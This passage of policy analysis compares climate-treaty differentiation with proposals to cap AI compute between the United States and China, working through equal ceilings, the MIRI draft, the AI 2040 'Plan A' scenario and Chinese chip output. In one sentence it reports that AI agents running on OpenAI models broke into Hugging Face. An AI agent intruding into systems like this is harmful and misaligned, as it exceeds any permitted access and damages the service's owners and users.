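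The convention set no binding limits on emissions. In Berlin in 1995, its members agreed to negotiate such limits for developed countries only, leaving 129 developing countries, including China, with no new commitments.

Before the negotiators had finished, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution, advised against signing any agreement that bound developed countries unless developing ones took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the "same compliance period", or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. It passed 95 to 0, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. The resolution was non-binding, as an article in the Congressional Record (1997) pointed out, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. Its sponsors included Jesse Helms, Trent Lott and Richard Lugar, who all voted against the nuclear test ban two years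 later.

The senators wanted commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions rather than equal cuts, so a developing country could have met their condition by promising to slow the growth of its emissions. They rejected any round of limits that bound developed countries while exempting developing ones, even temporarily. They expected developing countries' emissions to exceed those of developed countries as early as 2015, and China's alone passed those of the United States in about 2006.

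The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, still gave targets only to developed countries. As a group they were to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The American target was a 7 per cent cut, and China had no target. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

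### China's position from Copenhagen to Paris

By the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, China was the world's largest emitter. In *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation*, Premier Wen (2009) called differentiated responsibilities the "core and bedrock" of climate cooperation. He said developed countries had produced 80 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions since the Industrial Revolution and still emitted far more per head, while much of what poor countries emitted was for survival.

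Wen did pledge that China would cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. A target of this kind slows the growth of emissions without capping them. If the economy triples while emissions per unit fall by that much, total emissions still rise by 65 to 80 per cent.

He also said that China's target was unconditional and not linked to any other country's. According to Third World Network, a Chinese official called the measures "autonomous domestic mitigation actions" in a letter to the UNFCCC the following month. That wording mattered because the Americans wanted outside checks on China's cuts, and China did not want foreigners inspecting what it regarded as its own policy. The two sides settled on "international consultations", a much weaker procedure than inspection.

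In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping found a way around the dispute by letting each country set its own kind of target. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. The two countries also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the old principle. This addition allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer.

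The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, adopted in December 2015, uses almost the same words. Every member, rich or poor, must submit a pledge every five years, and each pledge must go further than the last. Members choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them, only to take measures aimed at doing so. Developing countries' emissions may peak later, and Article 4 encourages these countries to move "over time" towards economy-wide emission limits. The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, calls this a "nuanced form of differentiation".

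Article 4 also says that developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute cuts. The final draft had said "shall", until American negotiators had it changed in the last hours of the conference. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, and Obama wanted to join without asking for it.

### An absolute target and an American exit

On 24 September 2025 Xi announced China's first absolute limit on emissions. The table shows how its promises had changed.

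| Year | China's promise | What it meant for total emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 40–45 per cent less carbon dioxide per unit of output by 2020 | Could keep rising with the economy |
| 2014 | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 | Could rise for about 16 more years |
| 2021 | Peak before 2030, carbon neutrality before 2060 | Could rise for up to nine more years |
| 2025 | All greenhouse gases 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035 | Must fall, from a level China has not stated |

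China filed the pledge on 3 November 2025, according to the UNFCCC registry entry *China's 2035 National Determined Contributions* (2025). In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025), Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called it a "big psychological jump for the Chinese". But experts told Carbon Brief that only a cut of at least 30 per cent would be compatible with a 1.5°C limit on warming, and the independent Climate Action Tracker rates the target as less than China's fair share.

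China may also have given up little. Some of Carbon Brief's analysis suggests that Chinese emissions had already peaked, and Climate Action Tracker thought existing policies would achieve similar cuts. As with the 1996 test ban, Beijing accepted a limit when it had nearly finished doing what the limit restricted. Accepting one was still a large change for a country that, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *China's New Climate Targets*, contributed about 90 per cent of the previous decade's growth in emissions.

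Xi reaffirmed the principle in the same speech, saying that countries must honour common but differentiated responsibilities and that developed ones should lead, as CGTN (2025), China's international broadcaster, reported. The day before, Premier Li Qiang had said that China would stop seeking new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization talks. China is evidently willing to give up some privileges of that status, but it chooses which ones and when.

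The United States, by contrast, gave notice on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). On 27 February 2026 it gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). No other country had followed the United States in leaving the Paris Agreement by January 2026, according to El País' *EE UU consuma su fuga de la lucha climática* (2026).

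Donald Trump had already taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement once, and Joe Biden rejoined it in February 2021, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The country could rejoin again. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that American lawmakers promised to come back "with humility" at the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey, where Washington sent no official delegation.

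### Ten extra years for the ozone treaty

Later deadlines for developing countries worked well in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per head a year could delay each step by ten years. China and India still stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

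Developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals in the original treaty, by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010, with small exceptions in both groups. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers the gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators, also staggers its timetable. Developed countries began cutting those gases in 2019, and China plans to cut its production and use of them by 10 per cent by 2029.

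The ozone treaty had several advantages that a compute cap would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so a country that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators. The fund covered much of the cost. Scientists could also detect cheating from air samples, which cannot reveal a hidden data centre. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

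### Sharing out compute

Each of these climate arguments implies a different way of dividing a fixed amount, and the choice matters a great deal even for emissions. El País reports that China produces 30 per cent of current greenhouse gas emissions and the United States 11 per cent. By the same report, however, China emits 11 tonnes per head and the United States 18, and China has produced 12 per cent of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1850, compared with 20 per cent for the United States.

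*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two carbon-market methods that regulators could use to divide compute among companies. Under grandfathering, a company's allowance is its past use multiplied by a reduction factor. Under benchmarking, it is the company's output multiplied by an efficiency standard. Applied to countries, grandfathering gives a freeze or an equal percentage cut, while benchmarking resembles Wen's target because a larger economy may use more.

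Suppose again that the leading power has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10, and that they must share the present total of 110 in every row but the last. The table uses rough population figures for the United States (340 million) and China (1.4 billion), and assumes that the American economy is 1.6 times the size of China's at market exchange rates.

| Rule | Leading power | Trailing power |
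| --- | --- | --- |
| Current levels | 100 | 10 |
| Size of economy | 68 | 42 |
| Historical total, equal for both after ten years | 50.5 | 59.5 |
| Per head | 21 | 89 |
| Later peak, trailing power doubles yearly for three years | 100 | 80 |

The rule in the table's historical row counts all the compute each side has ever used, then divides the next ten years' compute so that both end with the same total. The calculation assumes that each side's compute has doubled every year until now, so all past use adds up to only about one year at the present level, and the rule comes close to an equal split. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, most chips are obsolete within a few years. Know-how does build up in AI, and the leading power would keep it under every rule in the table.

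Letting the trailing power peak later is the only one of these rules that narrows the gap without requiring the leading power to switch anything off. But the length of the delay has to suit how fast compute grows. If its compute doubled every year, the trailing power would overtake the leader in about three years and four months. With the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay, it would reach 10,240 units, over a hundred times the leader's total.

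The ozone negotiators avoided that problem by setting the limit at 0.3 kilograms per head, roughly a quarter of American consumption at the time. The same fraction would not hold China back much, because its population is four times as large. A quarter of the American level of compute per head would allow China about 103 units, slightly more than the United States has in the example. A grace period with that ceiling would therefore end near parity, much like an equal ceiling set high enough for the trailing power to grow into.

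### How well the precedent transfers

The 2014 announcement is the most useful model for compute. Washington could pledge to hold its compute at a certain level, and Beijing could name the year and level at which its own would peak, so neither would have to accept the other's formula. A written Chinese ceiling might also meet the demand senators made in 1997, if it took effect in the same period as the American one.

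Pledges that tighten over time would also suit a compute cap, because better algorithms keep increasing what can be done under it. But five years between pledges would be far too long. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute under a fixed cap rises 243-fold in five years, and at sixfold a year it rises nearly 8,000-fold. Neither side could rely on an agreement that the other may leave at a year's notice, as the United States left Paris, because a rival could double its chips in that year.

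The more serious difficulty is that compute gives a country military power and carbon emissions do not. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the United States equally whether China or America emits it. Even without a military threat, American senators voted 95 to 0 against exempting China from emissions limits, mainly for fear of losing jobs and trade. Letting China's compute peak later would also let it shrink an American military advantage. The United States would therefore have reason to refuse the growth that makes the deal acceptable to China.

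China would also convince few people that it is a poor latecomer. It has some of the world's best AI models, many researchers and the money to build data centres, and it is short of advanced chips mostly because of American export controls. India has a stronger claim to differentiated treatment, and if duties depended on capability, India could ask China to accept those of a developed country.

Beijing has a better argument on responsibility. American companies trained the largest models first, and agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. But while warming comes from accumulated emissions, the danger from AI does not come mainly from accumulated past use. A state that builds an equally dangerous system later adds as much risk as the state that built one first.

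### What Beijing says about AI and development

It is unclear whether any Chinese official has publicly compared compute limits with climate duties. The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" does not appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023 and which remains Beijing's basic statement on AI governance.

The initiative does make the related claim that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system, and it calls for a greater voice for developing countries. It also opposes technological monopolies and the use of unilateral measures to disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls.

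China has since put most of its diplomatic effort into capacity building, which means helping poorer countries with training, infrastructure and access to technology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. A year later Beijing published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

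These proposals resemble the part of the climate bargain that offers developing countries money, technology and room to grow. They do not include a duty on the leading states to make cuts, which China has demanded on climate since the 1990s and on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. Beijing may leave it out because it wants to supply AI to poorer countries, and a principle that put the heaviest limits on the strongest AI states would apply to China too.

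## Equal ceilings set above the trailing power

An equal ceiling gives both powers the same upper limit on compute. If negotiators set it well above what the trailing power has now, that power has room to grow. The leading power reaches the limit first and has to wait while the trailing power keeps growing. Japan asked for a common upper limit on warships in 1934. American and Soviet leaders agreed on equal ceilings for missile launchers at Vladivostok in 1974, when their forces were already roughly level. The United States and China would start much further apart in compute.

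### How long catching up takes

Suppose again that the leading power has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10, and that neither may exceed 200. The leader doubles its compute every year, and the trailing power triples its own.

| | Leading power | Trailing power | Leading power with no cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 200 | 30 | 200 |
| After 2 years | 200 | 90 | 400 |
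| After 2.7 years | 200 | 200 | 660 |

The leader reaches the cap after one year. The trailing power has to grow twentyfold to reach it, which takes ln(20) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.7 years. Without a cap, the trailing power would still catch up because it grows faster, but that would take ln(10) ÷ ln(1.5), or about 5.7 years. Each side would then have about 5,100 units.

If the growth rates are swapped, the leader reaches 200 units in under eight months and the trailing power gets there after 4.3 years. Without a cap, the trailing power would never catch up, and after those 4.3 years it would have 200 units against the leader's 11,500 or so. An equal ceiling therefore helps the trailing power most, and constrains the leader most, when the leader would otherwise pull further ahead.

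This assumes that the trailing power can get the chips. If export controls limited its compute growth to 20 percent a year, it would need more than 16 years to reach the ceiling, and few treaties on a fast-moving technology would last that long.

### Choosing the terms

The level decides who waits and for how long. This table gives the number of years until each side reaches various ceilings.

| Ceiling | Leader, doubling yearly | Trailing power, tripling yearly | Leader, tripling yearly | Trailing power, doubling yearly |
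| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

If the trailing power builds faster, a higher ceiling shortens the leader's wait, from 1.7 years at 200 units to less than a year at 1,000. Above about 5,100 units, the ceiling does not affect the date of parity. If the leader builds faster, a higher ceiling lengthens its wait.

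The negotiators would also have to agree on what to count. As with the other caps, a limit on the compute used in each training run would make only the largest runs equal, and a limit on the number of chips would favour the side with faster ones.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues converts every chip to H100 equivalents, measured in a 16-bit number format. Because developers can do more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

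Measuring training compute may also miss part of the danger. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of the main training run as a rough proxy for risk and expect governments may later have to limit post-training or the running of finished models.

The treaty's duration matters most to the trailing power. If the treaty in the first example ended after two years, the trailing power would have 90 units against the leader's 200. That is much better than the 90 against 400 it would have had with no treaty, but it would still be behind. The leader has the strongest reason to leave just before the trailing power catches up.

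A ceiling can also rise on a schedule. Suppose it starts at the leader's current 100 units and rises by half each year. The leader keeps growing, but more slowly. The trailing power, still tripling, catches up after 3.3 years, when each side has about 385 units.

The treaty would also have to settle what happens once the trailing power reaches the ceiling. By then its factories are making enough chips to triple its compute in a year, while the leader's industry has supplied little at home beyond replacements. If the treaty collapsed that day, the trailing power could have 600 units a year later, and the leader would have 400 if it managed to restart at its old pace. Washington would then have the same reason to worry about the trailing power's factories that Kato Kanji had to worry about American ones in 1921.

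### What the published numbers would permit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared four numerical proposals, which would cap a training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Only some of these would let a trailing power train with more compute than it already uses. The table compares the caps with DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an American run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Limit on one run | A developer at DeepSeek-V3's scale | An American developer at 10²⁶ FLOP |
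| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Must shrink to less than a third | Must shrink to a hundredth |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | May grow threefold | Must shrink to a tenth |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | May grow 300-fold | May grow tenfold |

Chinese developers have probably trained larger models since V3, so their real headroom is smaller. The lowest limit would still be a prohibition for both countries, and the highest would not constrain anyone for some time. At threefold growth a year, a developer at V3's scale would need about five years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

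High limits are easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, a hidden site just under that size could break the 10²⁴ limit in three days, the 10²⁵ limit in a month and the 10²⁷ limit in about eight years.

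### The MIRI draft

The lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute. They set the limit slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms.

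The proposed limits depend on the size of the training run. A developer could do a run below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, without telling anyone. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Owners would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit.

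Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each, which somewhat hindered work on larger warheads. Like their draft, it limited the size of each experiment but not the number of experiments.

Owners could keep running the models they had already trained. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and many had open weights that no government could recall. The draft's separate limit on post-training would apply to all these models.

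The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues give three reasons. If research continued, algorithms would keep improving until inspectors had to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to two years of progress at the usual rate. Finally, somebody might find a way to build AI with few chips, which would make limits on chips useless.

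To enforce the ban, an international technical body would keep a list of approved methods, and any run above 10²² FLOP could use only those. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes enforcement more feasible than it sounds. But American companies, whose best methods are often secret, would have to show those methods to inspectors or stop using them in large runs.

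China would gain a good deal of control. The United States and China would be the first two members of the executive council, and either could veto a change in the thresholds. A country with 10 units of compute would therefore have the same say as a country with 100. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold without the council, but only for thirty days. Scher and colleagues list among the costs that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

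The ceiling would give China little room to grow, however, because both countries would stop at a level that DeepSeek passed in 2024. The Chinese government could accept that if it mainly wanted to avoid losing, but not if it expected to win. The council would also need other countries to join, since Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would otherwise catch up within a couple of years.

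### Plan A

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this course Plan A and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the delay works. Each country first locates nearly all of the other's chips, and both then move their chips into data centres that the other can audit. From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models there under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause development at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on AI safety over the following years.

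According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which draws on the scenario's supplements, the world's total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the shares change as follows.

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 80 per cent | 35 per cent |
| China | 8 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Rest of the world | 12 per cent | 45 per cent |

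The starting shares match the 100 and 10 units of the example. By 2040 American compute would have grown more than 4,000-fold and China's about 25,000-fold, so the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, even though the gap in units would be far larger. Nobody would have to switch anything off. China would also get American methods, because companies would have to publish their algorithms. A consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use.

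Kokotajlo's team thinks Beijing could plausibly accept equal ceilings. China would share the American fear that AI was moving too fast, and because it was losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

To discourage cheating, each side would place its new data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the rival. Each country could store as much compute as it held before the deal, out of the other's reach.

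That storage rule gives China little incentive to enforce the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would presumably lose its own in return. Forethought calculates that the American advantage would then rise from about 2 to 1 back to 10 to 1, so China would lose most of what it had gained from the deal.

It is also unclear who would decide how fast the ceiling rises. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has no decision procedures and so is only half a deal. A co-author of the plan replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The co-author thought that open research and the threat to each other's data centres would be a significant improvement even if governments had to muddle through case by case. This gap is serious for a trailing power, because if the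 ceiling rises only when both sides agree, the leader could freeze it by refusing.

The team does not claim the plan is likely. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance. They also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

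### The leader's objection

The leader objects that it alone has to stop. In the first example, it adds nothing for 1.7 years while its rival grows from 30 units to 200. By the end, the leader has given up about 460 units it would otherwise have built, while the trailing power gives up nothing until it draws level.

Friedman applies this to Plan A. Access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up would appeal to Beijing, but Washington would probably refuse both. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. In his view, better inspections cannot fix this, because they only show whether each side is keeping to the terms, and one side would never have accepted them. He also doubts that Beijing would want an international consortium, since it might prefer weaker AI under its own control.

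In a 2026 article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They consider it a category error to count and cap AI like a weapon, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industry behind it, including chip factories and skilled people. On that view, the leader loses both the 460 units and the orders that keep its chip industry ahead.

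The leader may have an alternative to any treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong export controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could slow its own companies by domestic law without fear that others would overtake them, at least for a while. This option weakens the longer Chinese developers stay close behind.

Negotiators could try to make an equal ceiling easier for the leader to accept by setting it higher. With a ceiling of 1,000 units, a leader that doubles its compute yearly builds freely for 3.3 years and then waits less than a year. But a higher ceiling would not make the deal more acceptable to a leader that expects to widen its lead, and a president who signed it in 2027 would leave a successor to enforce it.

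The trailing power could also compensate the leader for waiting. It needs 190 more units to reach a ceiling of 200, and it could promise to buy many of them from the leader's chip companies, whose customers at home have stopped expanding. China could also guarantee supplies of rare earths. Nvidia would like such a deal, but Beijing would like it less if its priority is a domestic chip supply.

A treaty could also slow the trailing power's climb. If it limited that power's compute growth to 50 per cent a year, the trailing power would reach 200 units after 7.4 years instead of 2.7, and the American lead would outlast the next two presidential elections. A trailing power that expected to triple its compute every year would reject this, because it would draw level after 5.7 years with no treaty at all. In this example, any growth limit below about 70 per cent a year would delay parity beyond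 that point. A trailing power that expected its compute only to double each year, and so never to catch up, might still accept.

Under a ceiling that rises by half each year, the leader could at least tell its voters that it was still building. This version may be the easiest to defend in Washington, but it would also slow AI the least.

### Headroom and safety

People who want a cap because AI is dangerous object instead that headroom permits the growth the cap was meant to prevent. In the first example, the two powers have 110 units between them today and 400 at parity. Without a cap they would have about 860 by then, so the ceiling prevents more than half of that total but still lets their compute almost quadruple. It also lets two states do runs of 200 units, whereas today only one can do a run of 100.

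Algorithmic progress makes the ceiling riskier. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the 200 units each side has after 2.7 years will do the work of about 4,000 today, forty times what the leader can do now. If nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, a ceiling that allows forty times the leader's current effective compute could easily be above that scale.

Forethought, which supports the basic idea of Plan A, thinks the accumulated compute would also make a breakdown more dangerous. It fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Kokotajlo's team estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, after compute had grown 100-fold, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion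 could take less than a day. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought argues that if a runaway explosion is coming anyway and would almost certainly be fatal, speeding it up does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the headroom could cause a disaster.

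Kokotajlo's team would let compute grow while holding back software because algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Larger models that reason in readable text are also probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot follow.

Forethought tentatively leans the other way. It would start by banning new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If that proved unsafe, governments could allow more compute later, whereas hardly any government would agree to demolish data centres it had already built. Forethought also worries that Plan A would leave China in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed, and it is interested in versions that do more to keep the present balance. A ban on new data centres would require Beijing to accept an initial freeze at 10 to 1 and trust Washington to lift it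 later.

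## How far Chinese chips are closing the gap

Room to grow under a compute cap is of little use to a country that cannot get the chips to fill it. Estimates of China's computing power range from 2 per cent of America's to almost half, largely because they measure different things. Some count the compute that Chinese factories produce in a year, while others count the chips installed in China, many of which come from Nvidia. Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

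### Yearly production

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He gave no method for this estimate, and a low figure helps justify the tighter export controls he wants.

Sales data provide a rough check on McGuire's figure. The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000, Huawei 572,000, and four other Chinese designers a combined 380,000 or so. At that pace, the five Chinese companies would ship about 1.9 million chips in a year. If each is equivalent to half an H100, and American firms sell 10 million chips in the year, each equivalent to three H100s, Chinese output would be about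 3 per cent of American output. McGuire's figure therefore looks slightly low.

Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, roughly estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and has about a seventh of the low-precision throughput of the newer B300.

Some of the chips Huawei ships may not be Chinese-made. In 2025 US officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* traces much of the difference to processors Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms. Huawei may still have been using up that stock in 2026.

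Huawei's growth has also mostly replaced Nvidia chips. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in China than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose only about 5 per cent. The analysts' forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* may be right, but China could reach that share and still have too few chips.

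### The installed stock

The table compares McGuire's figure for production with three estimates of what each country already has.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McGuire, 2026 | AI compute produced in the year | 100 (American firms) | 2 | 50 to 1 |
| CSIS, end of 2025 | AI chips, whatever their speed | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
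| Epoch AI, 2025 | Share of world AI compute | 70 per cent | 15 per cent | 5 to 1 |
| Wu Hequan, 2026 | Share of all computing capacity | 46 per cent | 21 per cent | 2 to 1 |

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected its totals from shipment data. China's 4.6 million chips were 2.7 million Nvidia chips that met the export rules of the time and 1.9 million Huawei chips. The count leaves out smuggled chips. It also counts slow and fast chips equally, so the American lead in computing power is larger than 3 to 1. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports the Epoch AI shares and an estimate by the think tank RAND that the American advantage in clusters of the best chips could be tenfold.

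Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) reports that Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave his figures at a conference in September. His 21 per cent matches an estimate for June 2025 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026). That estimate covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. China's share of AI compute alone is about 20 per cent, based on CAICT's totals.

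CAICT used to claim a far larger share for China. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) gave China 52 per cent of the world's "smart" computing power and the United States 19 per cent, according to The Hindu. American companies have built a great deal since then, but it is hard to believe that China ever had more than twice the American total. Epoch and CAICT were probably counting different machines.

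Compute comparisons also depend on the number format. CSIS credited leading American laboratories with 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024, at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and concluded that they had about 30 times the compute China planned for its national network. An H100 reaches that speed only when it uses 8-bit numbers and skips zeros. At the training peak of 10¹⁵ given earlier, the ratio would be about 7.

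Other measures differ even more. China's industry ministry reported 1,882 exaflops of AI compute in early 2026. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about a thousand H100s. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared this with China's total on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list uses a demanding 64-bit test and includes only machines whose owners submit results, so the difference is weak evidence of hidden chips.

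### Whether China's share is growing

According to CAICT, the world's computing capacity grew 117 per cent in the year to June 2025, while China's grew 73 per cent. China's share therefore fell from about 27 per cent to 21 per cent.

China has since built AI compute faster. Its total reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). In the year to June, it grew 177 per cent. If the world's AI compute doubled over the year to June, China's share rose from 20 per cent to about 28 per cent, but if it quadrupled, China's share fell to about 14 per cent.

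Wu expects China to have 30 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030. Liu Wenqiang, of a Chinese industry research centre, said at the conference Xinhua covered that China's AI compute would approach 10,000 exaflops by then, which implies growth of less than 40 per cent a year from now. Both forecasts can be right only if the world's total, which more than doubled in the year to June 2025, grows by less than 50 per cent a year.

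But forecasts of Chinese compute have tended to be too low. Tao cites a 2025 IDC projection of 2,782 exaflops for 2028, and the official count had nearly reached that by September 2026. IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur now project 10,524 exaflops for 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

CSIS argues that whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips in one place matters more than how many chips China has in total. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, about 100,000 chips, and perhaps keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. By 2030, training a leading model may take millions of chips, and a small national total would then constrain even the best-supplied laboratory.

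### What limits Chinese production

Huawei's chip sales in China are limited by supply rather than demand. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, admitted that the company cannot make enough chips to meet demand at home, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He also said in September that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but IDC's figures for the first half do not support this.

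The basic limit on Chinese chips is lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the only company that sells them, ASML of the Netherlands, is barred from selling them to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine pattern through several exposures. That worked well enough to surprise experts in 2022, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

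CSIS reported that Huawei was testing its own EUV machine and hoped for volume production by 2027. Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged in 2026 that Chinese chipmaking still relied on older machines, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei is working on a technique it calls LogicFolding and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Chinese chips will therefore probably remain slower than the best American ones until at least 2030, and China will have to compensate by using more of them. Huawei is already planning clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

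Those numbers depend on yield, the share of working chips on each silicon wafer. A wafer with room for 60 large processors would produce 18 working ones at a yield of 30 per cent and 36 at 60 per cent, with the same machines and almost the same cost. Yields usually improve with practice, so higher yield is the most likely source of fast growth over the next two years. Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yield, and CSIS expects Beijing to keep the figure secret.

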